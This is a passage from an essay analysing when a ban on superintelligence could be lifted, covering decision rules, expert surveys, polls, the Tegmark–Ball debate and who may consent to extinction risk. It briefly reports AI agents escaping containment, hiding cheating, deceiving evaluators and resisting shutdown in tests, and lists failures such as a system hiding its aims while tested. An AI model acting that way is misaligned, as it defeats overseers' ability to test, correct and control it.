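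The argument also doesn't identify which technologies can cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops in that class and thought the harm from nuclear power comparatively limited. Ten years later Sunstein wrote that genetically modified crops, and another author's example of nuclear power, looked "badly out of date" as examples of where to apply maximin. A superintelligence that could take control from humanity fits the class much better than a crop does, but the crop example shows how a sound argument about irreversible loss can lead people to ban the wrong thing. Requiring "near-certainty" also sets a limit on risk without giving a number.

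### Which threats are realistic

The obvious reply to the possibility of a disaster during the ban is that a government should ignore disasters that are merely conceivable. Otherwise, as in the collider debate, an invented catastrophe could block any choice. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic would exclude such catastrophes, but Sunstein finds it puzzling because dismissing a threat as unrealistic means judging its probability to be very low, and the rule was supposed to work without probabilities.

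The philosopher David Resnik's partial answer, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a threat can be plausible without an estimate of its probability if scientific arguments support it. For example, it may fit what is already known or resemble something that has happened. By that test, a failure of alignment is plausible, since AI agents have already escaped containment and hidden their cheating. Misleading tests are plausible too, given the cheating in Anthropic's experiment.

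The disaster during the ban is harder to judge because a war or pandemic would have to happen before the government lifted the ban, it would have to kill everyone, and a superintelligence would have to be able to prevent it. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens make a terrible disaster plausible, but there is much weaker evidence that one would leave no survivors or that superintelligence would arrive in time to stop it.

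If the government accepts only disasters that leave survivors, maximin again rejects lifting. Suppose the world after the disaster is worth 20. The worst outcome of waiting is then 20, while the worst outcome of lifting is still 0. Minimax regret still favors lifting, because a government that waited would regret losing 80 points if the disaster happened. It favors waiting only if the world after the disaster is worth more than 60, compared with the 90 that waiting yields without a disaster.

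To defend waiting under minimax regret, a government would therefore have to show that no realistic disaster during the ban could destroy a third of the value the world would otherwise have. It could hardly show that for nuclear war. Minimax regret in effect treats a war with perhaps a 1% chance of happening the same as one that is certain, which is a good reason not to base this decision on it alone.

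Advocates of a ban also have to justify leaving out some risks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) questions why one argument for pausing superintelligence considers only loss of control. If the aim is to reduce existential risk, its proponents should explain why they omit people using AI to make biological weapons, or a slow decline of human institutions.

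### Partial weights and mixed rules

In their 2026 paper, Dominitz and Manski give each state a *degree of membership* in the list of possible states, from 0 for impossible to 1 for full membership. Unlike probabilities, these weights don't have to add up to 1, so raising one state's weight needn't lower any other's. The decision-maker multiplies the regret in each state by that state's weight and then applies minimax regret as usual.

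In the example, give the disaster during the ban weight m and the other two states weight 1. The greatest regret from waiting becomes 100 × m or 10, whichever is larger, and the greatest regret from lifting stays at 40, so waiting is the better choice if m is below 0.4. The same method doesn't work for maximin, because a weight of 0 makes every option worth 0 in an impossible state. In this example, that state would become the worst case when it should not count.

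Dominitz and Manski also allow a "none of the above" state, in which the decision-maker can only set bounds on how much better one option is than another. This makes precise the worry that a new technology brings more unpleasant surprises than the status quo. Suppose the disaster has a weight of 0.5, which gives waiting a regret of 50 and lifting a regret of 40, so lifting is the better choice. Now add a "none of the above" state with a weight of 0.6, in which lifting could be up to 90 points worse than waiting and is never better. The regret from lifting rises to 54 (0.6 × 90), and waiting becomes the better choice.

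The method requires people to state, as weights, how seriously they take each possibility, but nobody knows how to choose those weights. Dominitz and Manski plan to study whether real decision-makers can choose them. Officials asked to justify a weight of 0.4 would probably talk about how likely the disaster was, even though the weight is not a probability.

Other rules combine expected value, which the break-even calculations use, with attention to the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to pay attention to the worst case. One is that probabilities are imprecise, so a cautious person assumes the unfavorable ones. The other is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Better evidence about the probabilities would weaken only the first reason.

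Suppose a government's best guess is a 55% chance that alignment holds, a 40% chance that it fails and a 5% chance that it would have held but a disaster kills everyone during the ban. On average, lifting the ban immediately is worth 60, waiting 65.5 and a permanent ban 38. A rule that mixes this average with each option's worst outcome ranks the options as the average does, because each option's worst outcome is worth 0. A rule that mixes the average with each option's greatest regret picks waiting only if the average gets at least 92% of the weight. With less, the rule favors lifting the ban immediately because of the disaster, even though the government gives it a 5% chance.

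A more promising rule is for the government to agree on a range for each probability, calculate each option's average value under the least favorable figures in those ranges, and pick the option with the highest result. If the chance that alignment fails is between 10% and 50%, and the chance of the disaster is between 1% and 5%, lifting the ban is worth 50 by this calculation and waiting is worth 60.5, so the government waits. It would lift the ban once the highest credible estimate of the chance that alignment fails fell below 29%.

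The 29% comes from the invented values, and a government that assigned extinction a value below 0 would get a much lower figure. But the rule has a practical advantage, because researchers would only need to rule out the highest estimates, not agree on the true risk. The rule is a risk limit applied to the top of the range, so it still requires choosing a number, which maximin seemed to make unnecessary.

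### A list of possibilities to rule out

Under maximin, a ban has no numerical limit. Cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 0.001% makes no difference to the rule, because the worst outcome of lifting the ban is still extinction. The ban can end only when the government no longer counts that outcome as a realistic possibility. In practice, the law would contain a list of possible failures, and developers would have to rule out each one before building superintelligence. The list might include these:

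- The system hides its aims while people test it.
- The system is safe, but a successor that it helps to build is not.
- Someone steals the system and removes its safeguards.
- The people who control the system use it to seize power permanently.
- The tests and the safety argument share a mistake that nobody has noticed.

The reviewers of the Large Hadron Collider did something similar when they gave a separate argument for each way that black holes might be dangerous. With a list, researchers know what to work on, and outsiders can check progress on one item without agreeing about the total risk.

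The government would need a second list, of disasters that could happen because the ban continues, such as a secret project or an engineered pandemic. It could shorten that list without lifting the ban, by enforcing the ban better and strengthening defences against pandemics. Chisholm and Clarke recommend measures that bring other benefits even if they fail in their main purpose. Pandemic defences are a good example, since they would save lives whether or not superintelligence arrived.

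Even with a list, officials have to decide how much risk to accept, because they must judge when the evidence is strong enough to cross off an item. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* treats any answer to how much understanding is enough as a claim that itself needs a justification. The small risks left by items that barely pass would also add up, as they do with separate limits for each outcome, so officials could set a sensible standard for one item only by considering the total risk.

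Either side could also manipulate the list to get the answer it wants. Opponents of superintelligence could add failures faster than anyone could study them, and a developer's allies could get the hard ones declared unrealistic. One safeguard would be to require, before the results come in, a written account of how each failure would happen and what evidence would remove it from the list. That requirement would exclude failures nobody has thought of, because no one could describe how they would happen or test for them. A government that kept them on the list anyway, with full weight, would never lift the ban.

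## Scientific consensus and public buy-in in place of a number

Someone has to judge when the evidence is good enough to rule out a failure on such a list. The Statement on Superintelligence would leave that judgment to broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. A government that adopted these two conditions would have to decide how to measure them, and its choice of method could determine whether they were met.

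### Whose agreement, and on what

A government could survey experts and require a fixed share of them, perhaps 90%, to call a plan safe. It could appoint a body to assess the evidence, as governments did for climate change with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Or it could wait until no serious researcher objected. A survey gives a definite result, but it gives equal weight to someone who has thought about the question for ten minutes and someone who has studied it for ten years. An assessment body can weigh arguments, though whoever appoints its members can strongly influence the result. Waiting for unanimity would give every serious researcher a veto, including any who stood to profit from the ban.

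Signed letters are poor evidence of consensus among AI experts, though they are commonly used as evidence of what experts think. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI development could speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing it deliberately. The letter doesn't show how many employees read it and declined to sign. Someone who believed that superintelligence would probably be safe could also have signed, because the signatories asked only for the means to slow down.

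The result also depends on who counts as an expert. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. They rated their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 1.57 among AI safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. A government that asked only safety researchers would hear that the danger is real, while one that asked all three groups would find that experts disagree. Safety researchers have studied the question most, but many probably chose the field because they were already worried. Company employees know most about unreleased systems, but they also gain most if the ban ends.

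Experts can agree on one statement and split over a very similar one. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

The Statement's wording also makes consensus harder to reach, because whether the work "will be done safely" depends on how developers behave as well as on whether a technique works. Scientists might all accept a method of controlling superintelligence and still disagree about whether a company racing its rivals would apply it properly.

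### The number inside a consensus

Suppose 100 experts assess a plan to build superintelligence. Ninety put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, and ten put it at 20%. Most people would call nine in ten a broad consensus, but the average estimate is about 2.1%, because the ten dissenters contribute 2 percentage points. Whether the plan meets a 1% limit depends on how the government combines the answers.

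| Way of combining the estimates | Result | Meets a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of experts who put the risk below 1% | 90% | Yes, if 90% is broad enough |
| Median | 0.1% | Yes |
| Average of the logarithms of the odds, converted back | 0.17% | Yes |
| Simple average | 2.1% | No |
| Highest estimate | 20% | No |

The simple average is the right choice if each expert is equally likely to have the correct view of the plan. There is then a 10% chance that the dissenters are right, much like the chance that a safety argument contains a flaw. The median is almost unaffected by dissent. It would still be 0.1% if 49 of the 100 experts put the risk at 20%.

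Averaging expert estimates can give too much weight to dissent when the limit is strict. Under a limit of one in a million, one expert in 100 who put the risk at 20% would raise the average to at least 0.2%, which is 2,000 times the limit, even if the other 99 put it at zero. A government that wanted a very strict limit would therefore need an assessment body to check whether each extreme estimate had a good argument behind it.

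Putting the conclusion in words would not avoid the problem. The IPCC's guidance defines likelihood terms numerically, and its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers any probability from zero to 1%. If an AI panel borrowed that scale, it could use the same phrase for a 1% chance of extinction and for one in a billion.

Whether someone calls a plan safe also depends on how large they think the risk is and how much risk they find acceptable. Two scientists who both put the chance of extinction at 1% will disagree about whether the plan is safe if one would accept 5% and the other 0.1%. More research won't settle that disagreement, and scientists have no special authority on how much risk other people should accept.

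*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, most of them current or former officials. It asked separately for their estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe and the highest chance they would accept. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above their own limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of the results, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), defines the catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths and describes the limit as the risk respondents would accept to maintain US leadership in AI.

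The respondents were deeply split on how much risk was acceptable. Although 61% put the risk at or above their limit, only 40% saw at least a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050, so roughly a fifth or more must have had a limit below 5%. The 61% includes anyone whose estimate exactly equalled their limit, even though they would find the risk just acceptable.

The survey is weak evidence about experts in general. The institute recruited respondents through professional networks, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which launched the Statement. Of 350 people invited, 111 took part, all based in the United States. They also answered questions about leadership in AI rather than the end of a ban, and about a catastrophe much smaller than extinction. Still, asking an expert panel for the two numbers separately would work well, because it would show whether members disagreed about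 the danger or only about how much of it to accept.

### How far researchers disagree, and why

Field's respondents fell into two broad camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that people could always switch off a misbehaving system and that future AI would have no goals of its own. The other saw AI as an agent that might escape control and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. Experts who disagreed about one of these beliefs were likely to disagree about several.

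The least worried respondents also knew least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence," the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. (This is inconsistent with the abstract, which reports that only 21% had heard of the idea.) The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

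Field's survey can't show that experts would agree if they learned more. People who worry about AI read more about its dangers, so the worry may come before the knowledge. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration is better evidence on this point, and it is discouraging, because the sceptics and the worried participants still disagreed widely after weeks of discussion.

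*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is far from a consensus that superintelligence would be safe, so the ban would stay under the Statement. But it is not a consensus for a permanent ban either. A researcher might want to slow down because of job losses or cyberattacks, and slowing is a much milder step than stopping.

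Critics also object to how surveys frame their questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that AI Impacts wrote many of its survey questions from the perspective of people who fear disaster. For some questions, researchers had to assume that somebody will eventually build AI that outperforms humans at every task. The complaint is reasonable for a general forecast, but it matters less for a decision about lifting a ban, because the government needs to know what would happen if somebody did build such AI.

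Summaries of surveys can also confuse an estimated probability with a share of people. The median answer in the national security survey was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the institute's announcement says that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) seems to make the same mistake. Its headline says that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, while its summary gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. An average estimate of 20% could mean that every scientist sees a 20% chance of catastrophe, in which case they agree that the danger is serious, or that one in five is certain of it and the rest see no risk, in which case they disagree completely.

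*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and the most promising remedies. It predicts that their answers would conflict for now, with no clear majority, but that their beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent, and it suggests that dialogue would speed this up. The prediction is plausible, but incidents that make the danger obvious would lead researchers to agree that superintelligence is unsafe. Agreement that it is safe would have to come from successful safety research, which may be much harder for outsiders to recognise.

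### What polls say about buy-in

The Future of Life Institute published a national American poll alongside the Statement. According to Hardin, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which would include people who were unsure and people who wanted only light regulation. The 64% is the better measure of support for the Statement.

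Later polls asked different questions. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an Associated Press-NORC survey whose main result was again 64%, but this was the share who thought AI was developing too fast, and someone could think so without wanting any ban. A Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), gives figures on both a pause and its possible downside from a September poll by Public First for Politico.

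| Poll of Americans | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable | 64% agree |
| Public First, September 2026 | Pause more advanced AI, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Public First, September 2026 | Let the US fall behind for the sake of safety, or accept risk to lead | 43% fall behind, 37% accept risk |
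| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Support for caution led by 17 points when Public First asked about a pause, but by only 6 when it asked about falling behind other countries. The questions differ in other ways too, but people plausibly favor caution less when they think about its possible downsides. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, a preference that a poll offering only a pause or full speed cannot show.

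The Public First question about falling behind comes fairly close to asking ordinary people how much risk they would accept, but it doesn't specify a probability. Someone willing to accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster to keep the lead would give the same answer as someone willing to accept 10%. Pollsters could ask for a number, but the answers would depend heavily on the format, as they did when researchers asked college graduates about extinction. A better method might be to offer specific bargains, such as a 1% chance of extinction in return for a cure for most cancers, and vary the chance until people refused.

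Information also changes people's answers, as Kestin and Soares found with their Harvard audience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most. If a government held a vote on superintelligence, the result might depend mostly on concerns about jobs.

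A fairer test of buy-in would give people the main arguments on both sides before asking them. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), published by the advocacy institute AIPI, sets out both. Opponents of early rules say that regulation would give up economic gains and strategic ground to China, and supporters answer that advanced models already deceive evaluators and resist shutdown in controlled tests. People who had heard both sides would give more stable answers, though someone would still have to choose the arguments.

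Those in the 64% who would wait for scientific agreement might well drop their objection once scientists agreed. Public buy-in would then be a weak second check on safety, because many voters would be relying on the same experts.

### The Tegmark and Ball debate

Tegmark defended the Statement in late 2025 against Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan; Shapira published the full transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark argued that anyone who rejects the Statement has to defend building superintelligence without scientific agreement that people can control it and without public support. He wanted AI companies, like makers of medicines and aircraft, to have to convince independent experts that a product is safe enough before selling it.

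Ball mainly objected that superintelligence is too nebulous to ban. He said a legal definition could easily cover a system that solves the great open problems in mathematics and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning, and he could imagine such a system being harmless. He also thought that scientists could learn whether superintelligence was safe only by building at least large parts of it. A ban would then have to make an exception for one approved group, which might become a dangerous monopoly. This is a serious problem for the Statement, which requires scientific consensus before the system is built, because much of the evidence for that consensus may have to come from building it.

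Tegmark replied that the law does not need to define superintelligence. It could list the harms society will not accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show that their systems will not cause them. This would put the burden of proof on the people who know most about the system and have the money to study it. Ball answered that regulators ask manufacturers for specific claims about an aircraft's parts, not for proof that it will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write equivalent claims for a system that can do almost anything.

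When Ball called the Statement vague, Tegmark said that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". He argued that laws against child pornography began with broad agreement that there should be some kind of ban, and that experts settled the definitions afterwards. The comparison supports the Statement as a campaign document, but it also shows why lawmakers need more precision. A law on child pornography has to specify an age, and a law that ends a ban on superintelligence when scientists call it safe would likewise have to specify how safe it must be.

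Tegmark's own examples are quantitative. He praised nuclear regulation for making companies calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years (the figure is a guideline in the NRC's safety policy, not a licensing requirement). He also said he would be happy to start with one light rule requiring a company to make "a good quantitative case" that its system will not overthrow the US government. Ball said he would not support a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but that its results would not worry him. Both men were more comfortable with a narrow question than with the Statement's two conditions.

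They disagreed more about public buy-in. Ball saw it as a way for special interests to stop progress, and feared that a board with union representatives and other interest groups would block a safe and useful model because it might displace jobs. Tegmark accepted that the signatories had many different reasons for signing. Some national security figures feared losing control, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders worried that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders saw a threat to human dignity. A superintelligence that was certain never to harm anyone would resolve the worry about control but perhaps not the other two. People who expect to lose their livelihoods have a legitimate reason to refuse a technology even if it is physically safe.

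Shapira asked Ball and Tegmark for their p(doom). Ball said about 0.01% and Tegmark said over 90%, but the answers differ partly because they were estimating different things. Ball gave the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people, and Tegmark gave the chance that humans lose control if governments do nothing. Tegmark called himself optimistic because he expected governments to act.

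In September 2026 Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The same month, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Ball's statement does not contradict his earlier estimate, since loss of control need not kill anyone. Even so, expert opinion can shift within a year, and a government that lifted a ban based on a consensus could not restore the ban if the experts changed their minds after somebody had built the system.

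### Requiring both

A numerical limit is clearer than the Statement's conditions. An estimate of 0.3% is plainly below a limit of 1%, but it is unclear whether 64% support is "strong". However, a limit is only as useful as the risk estimate compared with it. If the limit is one in a million, and experts cannot tell that risk from one in a thousand, the number gives a false impression of precision. Conditions in words avoid this problem, but people can easily sign the same sentence while meaning very different things by it.

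All three tests are open to manipulation. A developer can understate its risk, a government can appoint agreeable experts, and either side of the debate can pay for advertising before a vote. AI could make the manipulation of votes much worse. The national security practitioners' top-ranked threat in AI-enabled information operations was AI systems that run and adapt influence campaigns faster than anyone can counter them. A government could hardly treat a late swing toward superintelligence as genuine consent if it suspected that AI had produced it.

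Combining the tests would limit some of these weaknesses. The government would first set a risk limit for a stated outcome and choose how to combine the experts' estimates. Each expert would then publish an estimate and the reasons for it. If the combined estimate was below the limit, the public would vote. Setting the limit and the method first would make it harder to adjust them until a favoured plan passed. Publishing the estimates would let voters see how many experts disagreed and by how much.

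Each extra condition also makes a government more likely to keep the ban wrongly. Suppose, for illustration, that experts and voters would each reject a safe plan 20% of the time and accept a dangerous one 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, requiring approval from both cuts the chance of accepting a dangerous plan from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance of rejecting a safe one from 20% to 36%. If voters follow the experts, adding the vote leaves the rates at 10% and 20%.

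A vote would therefore be most useful on matters the experts had not judged, such as work, the distribution of power, and whether people want to share the world with something more capable than themselves. The government could ask the experts only about the risk of catastrophe and the voters about the plan as a whole. If the ban then stayed, people would know whether safety researchers had more work to do or the public did not want superintelligence even at that level of risk.

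## Who may accept the risk on behalf of everyone

*Standing* is the right to accept a risk on someone else's behalf. A national vote could show that one country's voters accept a plan, but if the plan failed it would also kill everyone outside that country. Americans, for example, are about 4% of the people at risk. Standing is separate from the size of the risk, because a group without standing can wrong people by exposing them even to a small danger.

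Häggström compares developing advanced AI to a taxi ride. The driver reaches a canal bridge that has begun to lift and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver has at least asked. Häggström writes that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking. Häggström concedes that advanced AI could bring far more good than five saved minutes. A larger benefit gives people more reason to agree, but they must still be asked, just as a surgeon who is sure that an operation is worthwhile must still ask the patient.

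### Eight billion vetoes

Doctors need a patient's informed consent, meaning that the patient understands the risks and agrees freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this rule lets one person with no medical training overrule many expert physicians. If everyone at risk from superintelligence had the same right, a single refusal would keep the ban in place. Even if each person were 99.9999% likely to agree, about 8,000 people would refuse.

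The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent does not fit projects that affect many people at once. Giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit such projects, and Häggström adds that it would stop the technological progress behind much of the world's wealth. With anything less than a veto, some people have no way to opt out, so Hansson thinks the term "informed consent" is wrong. He also objected that engineers often cannot say exactly whom a project affects, and that people asked for consent are given a finished proposal, when they should have helped work out the alternatives.

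Extinction would affect everyone, so identifying the people affected is easy. The objection about finished proposals still applies, because people asked to accept or refuse a developer's plan might all prefer an option they weren't offered, such as five more years of research.

The closest analogy may be geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Häggström cites the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong's 2016 discussion of consent to geoengineering. Nobody can opt out of a changed climate, and a change that helps one region may harm another. But the particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so people who never agreed could still get the spraying stopped. They might have no such remedy against a superintelligence.

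Someone who would have lived longer with superintelligence did not consent to the ban either. If everyone could veto both lifting the ban and keeping it, neither would be permissible. Medicine avoids this problem because doctors need consent to operate but not to refrain from operating. The same asymmetry favours a ban on superintelligence. It is less clear-cut here, because a government that enforces a ban also stops willing people from taking the risk, though they could not take it without imposing it on others.

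### Fair exchanges and imagined agreements

Hansson instead asks whether a risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each person exposed to it. Road traffic roughly fits, because drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone gains from being able to travel. But most people don't expose AI developers to a comparable danger, so what they receive in exchange would have to be a share of the benefits.

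Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still bear her share of the risk. They argue that fairness entitles her to a matching share of the gains if all goes well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider paying people for being put at risk, especially when the harm would kill them and so could not be compensated afterwards. They caution that charging innovators for the risks they impose, without rewarding them for the benefits they spread, could discourage useful work.

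At $10 million a life, compensating everyone for a 1% chance of death would take $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion in total, almost seven years of the world's output. No developer could pay that in advance, though it might be affordable after a success. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output would give everyone $40,000 a year. At 30% a year, that growth would take about fifteen years.

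Until then, the girl would have only a promise, which someone would have to enforce against whoever controlled a superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues themselves consider the extreme case in which one nation, organisation or person ends up owning everything. She might also have preferred to keep the 1%, and a payment she cannot turn down is closer to a compulsory purchase than to consent.

*Hypothetical consent* asks what people would agree to if they were well informed and reasoned clearly. Doctors rely on something like it when they treat an unconscious patient. Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation could support an argument of this kind, since a person who wanted only to live as long as possible would accept a very high risk. But the answer depends on which wishes the imagined person has, and real people, unlike the unconscious patient, can be asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin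 argued more generally that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

Real people could now make a related agreement to share the gains from superintelligence. Most have reason to accept such a deal because nobody knows for certain who will build it. Bostrom and colleagues observe that most people would rather be sure of control over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives. A company has less reason to sign as its lead grows, so the deal is probably easier to reach early.

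### Where interests part

Another substitute comes from *contractualism*, the view that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. In the best-known version, by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, we compare individual objections one at a time and do not add them together, so a billion small complaints cannot outweigh one very serious one.

In the case of superintelligence, the most serious complaint may come from people who would die during a delay. Suppose the transition has a 10% risk of catastrophe now and would have a 2% risk after ten years of research, and that success would end ageing and most disease. The table shows four people's chances of living to see a successful transition, using rough figures for deaths from ordinary causes.

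| Person | Chance of dying from other causes within ten years | Sees success if the ban ends now | Sees success if it ends in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.7% | 90% | 97% |
| 50-year-old | 5% | 90% | 93% |
| 80-year-old | 60% | 90% | 39% |
| Patient with months to live | 100% | 90% | 0% |

Anyone whose chance of dying within the decade is above about 8% does better if the ban ends now. This group includes the seriously ill and, roughly, people past their late fifties. They are a minority of the world's population, so if everyone voted only to improve their own chance of survival, the ban would stay.

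The contractualist test gives the opposite answer. The dying patient loses 90 percentage points by waiting, while the 20-year-old loses only 7 if the ban ends now, so the patient has the stronger objection. The patient's objection would remain stronger until the risk of extinction from lifting the ban now reached about 51%. Few contractualists would accept a 51% chance of extinction for the sake of one patient. They could reply that a person killed by someone else's project has a stronger complaint than a person who dies of a disease the project might have cured. That seems plausible, but the limit then depends entirely on how much stronger the complaint is, which the test doesn't determine.

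Bostrom finds that poor people also tend to gain from an early date. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, so the gap is smaller when Bostrom compares average remaining years, but it doesn't close. Poor people also have less comfortable lives to lose. But their willingness to gamble depends partly on how little richer countries share with them, so a rich government that took it as permission would be relying on hardship it could have relieved.

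Many people think public policy should give extra weight to the worst off, but it is not obvious whether the old or the young are worse off. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy, of which there is only one dose. Their claims to it seem about equal, so the number of years already lived seems to be the wrong measure. Total expected lifespan is a better one. By that measure, people of around 80 are the worst off in rich countries, since children can expect decades of medical progress and centenarians have already outlived almost everyone. Giving extra weight to 80-year-olds would favour an early date for superintelligence.

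Bostrom describes people's interests, but they may vote differently, for instance because many also want humanity to continue. It is therefore better to ask people than to infer their consent from a mortality table.

### Children and people not yet born

A vote would leave out many of the people who have the most to gain from waiting. About 30% of the world's population is under 18, and most countries do not let them vote. People not yet born cannot vote either, and there is disagreement over whether their lives should count in the calculation and who could speak for them.

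A government could appoint a trustee for future generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises and reviews public bodies but cannot overrule them. The argument for a trustee is that every living generation has a motive to gamble with the future for its own benefit, and otherwise nobody involved in the decision would have a duty to object. The main argument against it is that future people cannot choose the trustee or say that the trustee has misunderstood them. Who is born also depends on when the ban on superintelligence ends, so the trustee would represent the survival of humanity rather than any particular person.

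It is also unclear how many votes a trustee for future people should have. If votes were proportional to population, 10¹⁶ possible future lives would give the trustee more than a million votes for each living person's one, and the living would have effectively no say.

A trustee would sometimes vote to end the ban. In the earlier example of when to stop waiting, someone who cares only about humanity's survival would end the ban at a transition risk of about 1%, and someone who counts present-day deaths would end it at about 7%. The trustee and the living would disagree mainly about plans with a risk between those two figures. A power to delay such a plan, perhaps by sending it back for a second vote after five years, would suit the trustee's role, since five years matter little to the distant future. But about 4% of the people now alive would die during those five years.

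### A vote of the whole world

A world referendum would at least ask every adult who bears the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a classic defence of democracy, the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters decide independently and each is slightly more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be right. If each of 10,000 voters is right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The theorem helps with questions of fact, such as whether a safety method works, as long as voters do not all rely on the same experts. But it doesn't establish how much risk people ought to accept, because that question may have no correct answer.

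A global referendum would be very hard to hold, partly because many governments would not allow a free vote. An assembly of states would be easier to convene, but if each state had one vote, as in the United Nations General Assembly, countries with less than a tenth of the world's people could form a two-thirds majority. If votes were weighted by population, a narrow majority could still impose the risk on nearly four billion people who had refused it.

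In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) look for voting rules that protect such a minority. Each voter says how much they like each option and which options they find acceptable. Society then withholds consent from an option if too few people accept it, it burdens some minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

Their rule for minorities lets a group block an option if none of its members find it acceptable and all of them prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. That share must exceed one minus the group's share of the voters, so a group with 30% of the votes must rank an option below more than 70% of the list. The economist Hervé Moulin showed that blocking power in proportion to a group's size is the most a rule can give without sometimes rejecting every option. Hansson's dilemma is mathematically related, since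 a veto for each person goes far beyond Moulin's limit.

If the rule is applied to a ban and the only options are to lift it or keep it, each option is half of the list, so only a group with more than half of the votes can block lifting the ban. The minority then has no more protection than under ordinary majority rule. If the list instead had nine different plans for lifting the ban and one option to keep it, a 30% minority that wanted the ban could block the two plans it liked least. It could therefore rule out the most dangerous plans, but not superintelligence itself. Whoever writes the list decides how much protection the minority gets, which is a good reason to let the public propose options too.

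Dong and colleagues prefer a variant in which a minority has less power to block options that many others accept. In their tests on five datasets, including political elections and ethical evaluations of AI, rules that violated one of the three principles in theory also violated it in practice. None of the rules determines what share of the world should have to accept a plan. They write that the threshold depends on the application, and for a risk of extinction the case for 90% is much better than the case for 40%.

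### Governments, alone and in pairs

National governments already accept risks on their citizens' behalf when they license reactors and chemical plants, and voters can remove those governments. Their authority ends at the border, though the American government tested the first atomic bomb without asking any other country. A single country may have standing to impose a ban on superintelligence but not to end it, because a ban at home may delay benefits to foreigners, while lifting it exposes them to a new danger.

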